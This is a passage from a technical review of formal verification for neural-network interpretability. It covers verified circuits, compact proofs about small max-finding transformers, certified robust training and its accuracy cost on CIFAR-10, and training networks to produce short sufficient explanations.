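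The experiments use α,β-CROWN on image networks that are standard in verification research. According to the paper, its circuits come with proofs of faithfulness over the region, while even extremely small perturbations break the faithfulness of circuits found by sampling. This is an advantage on networks of that size, but it doesn't carry over to language models, where the combined network would be even harder to verify than the original. Even with a proof that a circuit matches the network, someone still has to work out what the circuit computes, which is the main task of mechanistic interpretability.

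*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) works in the opposite direction, using an understanding of the network to shorten proofs about its accuracy. It studies small transformers that read a list of numbers and return the largest. Running such a model on every possible list would prove how accurate it is, but there are about 17 million lists of just four whole numbers from 0 to 63. If researchers know how the attention head picks out the largest number, they can cover many lists with one argument.

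"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" tested 102 proof strategies on models trained to find a maximum, using 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding, and more faithful accounts of the mechanism gave tighter bounds on accuracy. This suggests measuring an explanation of a network's internals by how much it shortens a proof without weakening the bound. The main obstacle was noise in the weights with no structure anyone could describe. Each piece of noise was small, but the proofs had to assume the worst case for all of them together, which loosened the bounds. Ordinary verifiers lose precision in much the same way. A model trained on real text probably has far more of this noise than one trained to find a maximum.

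### Training networks to be easier to explain

If bounds are loose because of how a network was trained, different training may help. The largest network with verified explanations so far, CNN-7, was trained to make robustness easier to prove. Such training keeps many units stable over the region, which tightens the bounds and speeds up each query, but it also lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, networks trained for provable robustness at a radius of 8/255 typically classify only a little over half of the test images correctly, while ordinary networks exceed 95 per cent. The loss of accuracy is much smaller at smaller radii and on MNIST.

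*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, ICLR 2025) trains a network to give short explanations directly, which robust training does not. The network returns a class and a set of features meant to explain it. During training, the method replaces the features outside the set with constants, random values or values chosen by an attack, then runs the network again and penalises it if the class changes. A second penalty keeps the set small. The paper reports smaller and more faithful explanations than those from methods applied after training, with far less computation and comparable accuracy.

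The penalties only encourage sufficiency, so the network can still return a set that fails on some input. A verifier could check the set with a single query, which takes much less computation than searching for an explanation from scratch. If the query fails, the set is still a good starting point for the deletion algorithm. This approach would suit large networks, because the slow part of the search happens during training and each prediction needs only one proof. However, the verifier still has to finish that query, and training for short explanations doesn't by itself tighten the bounds.
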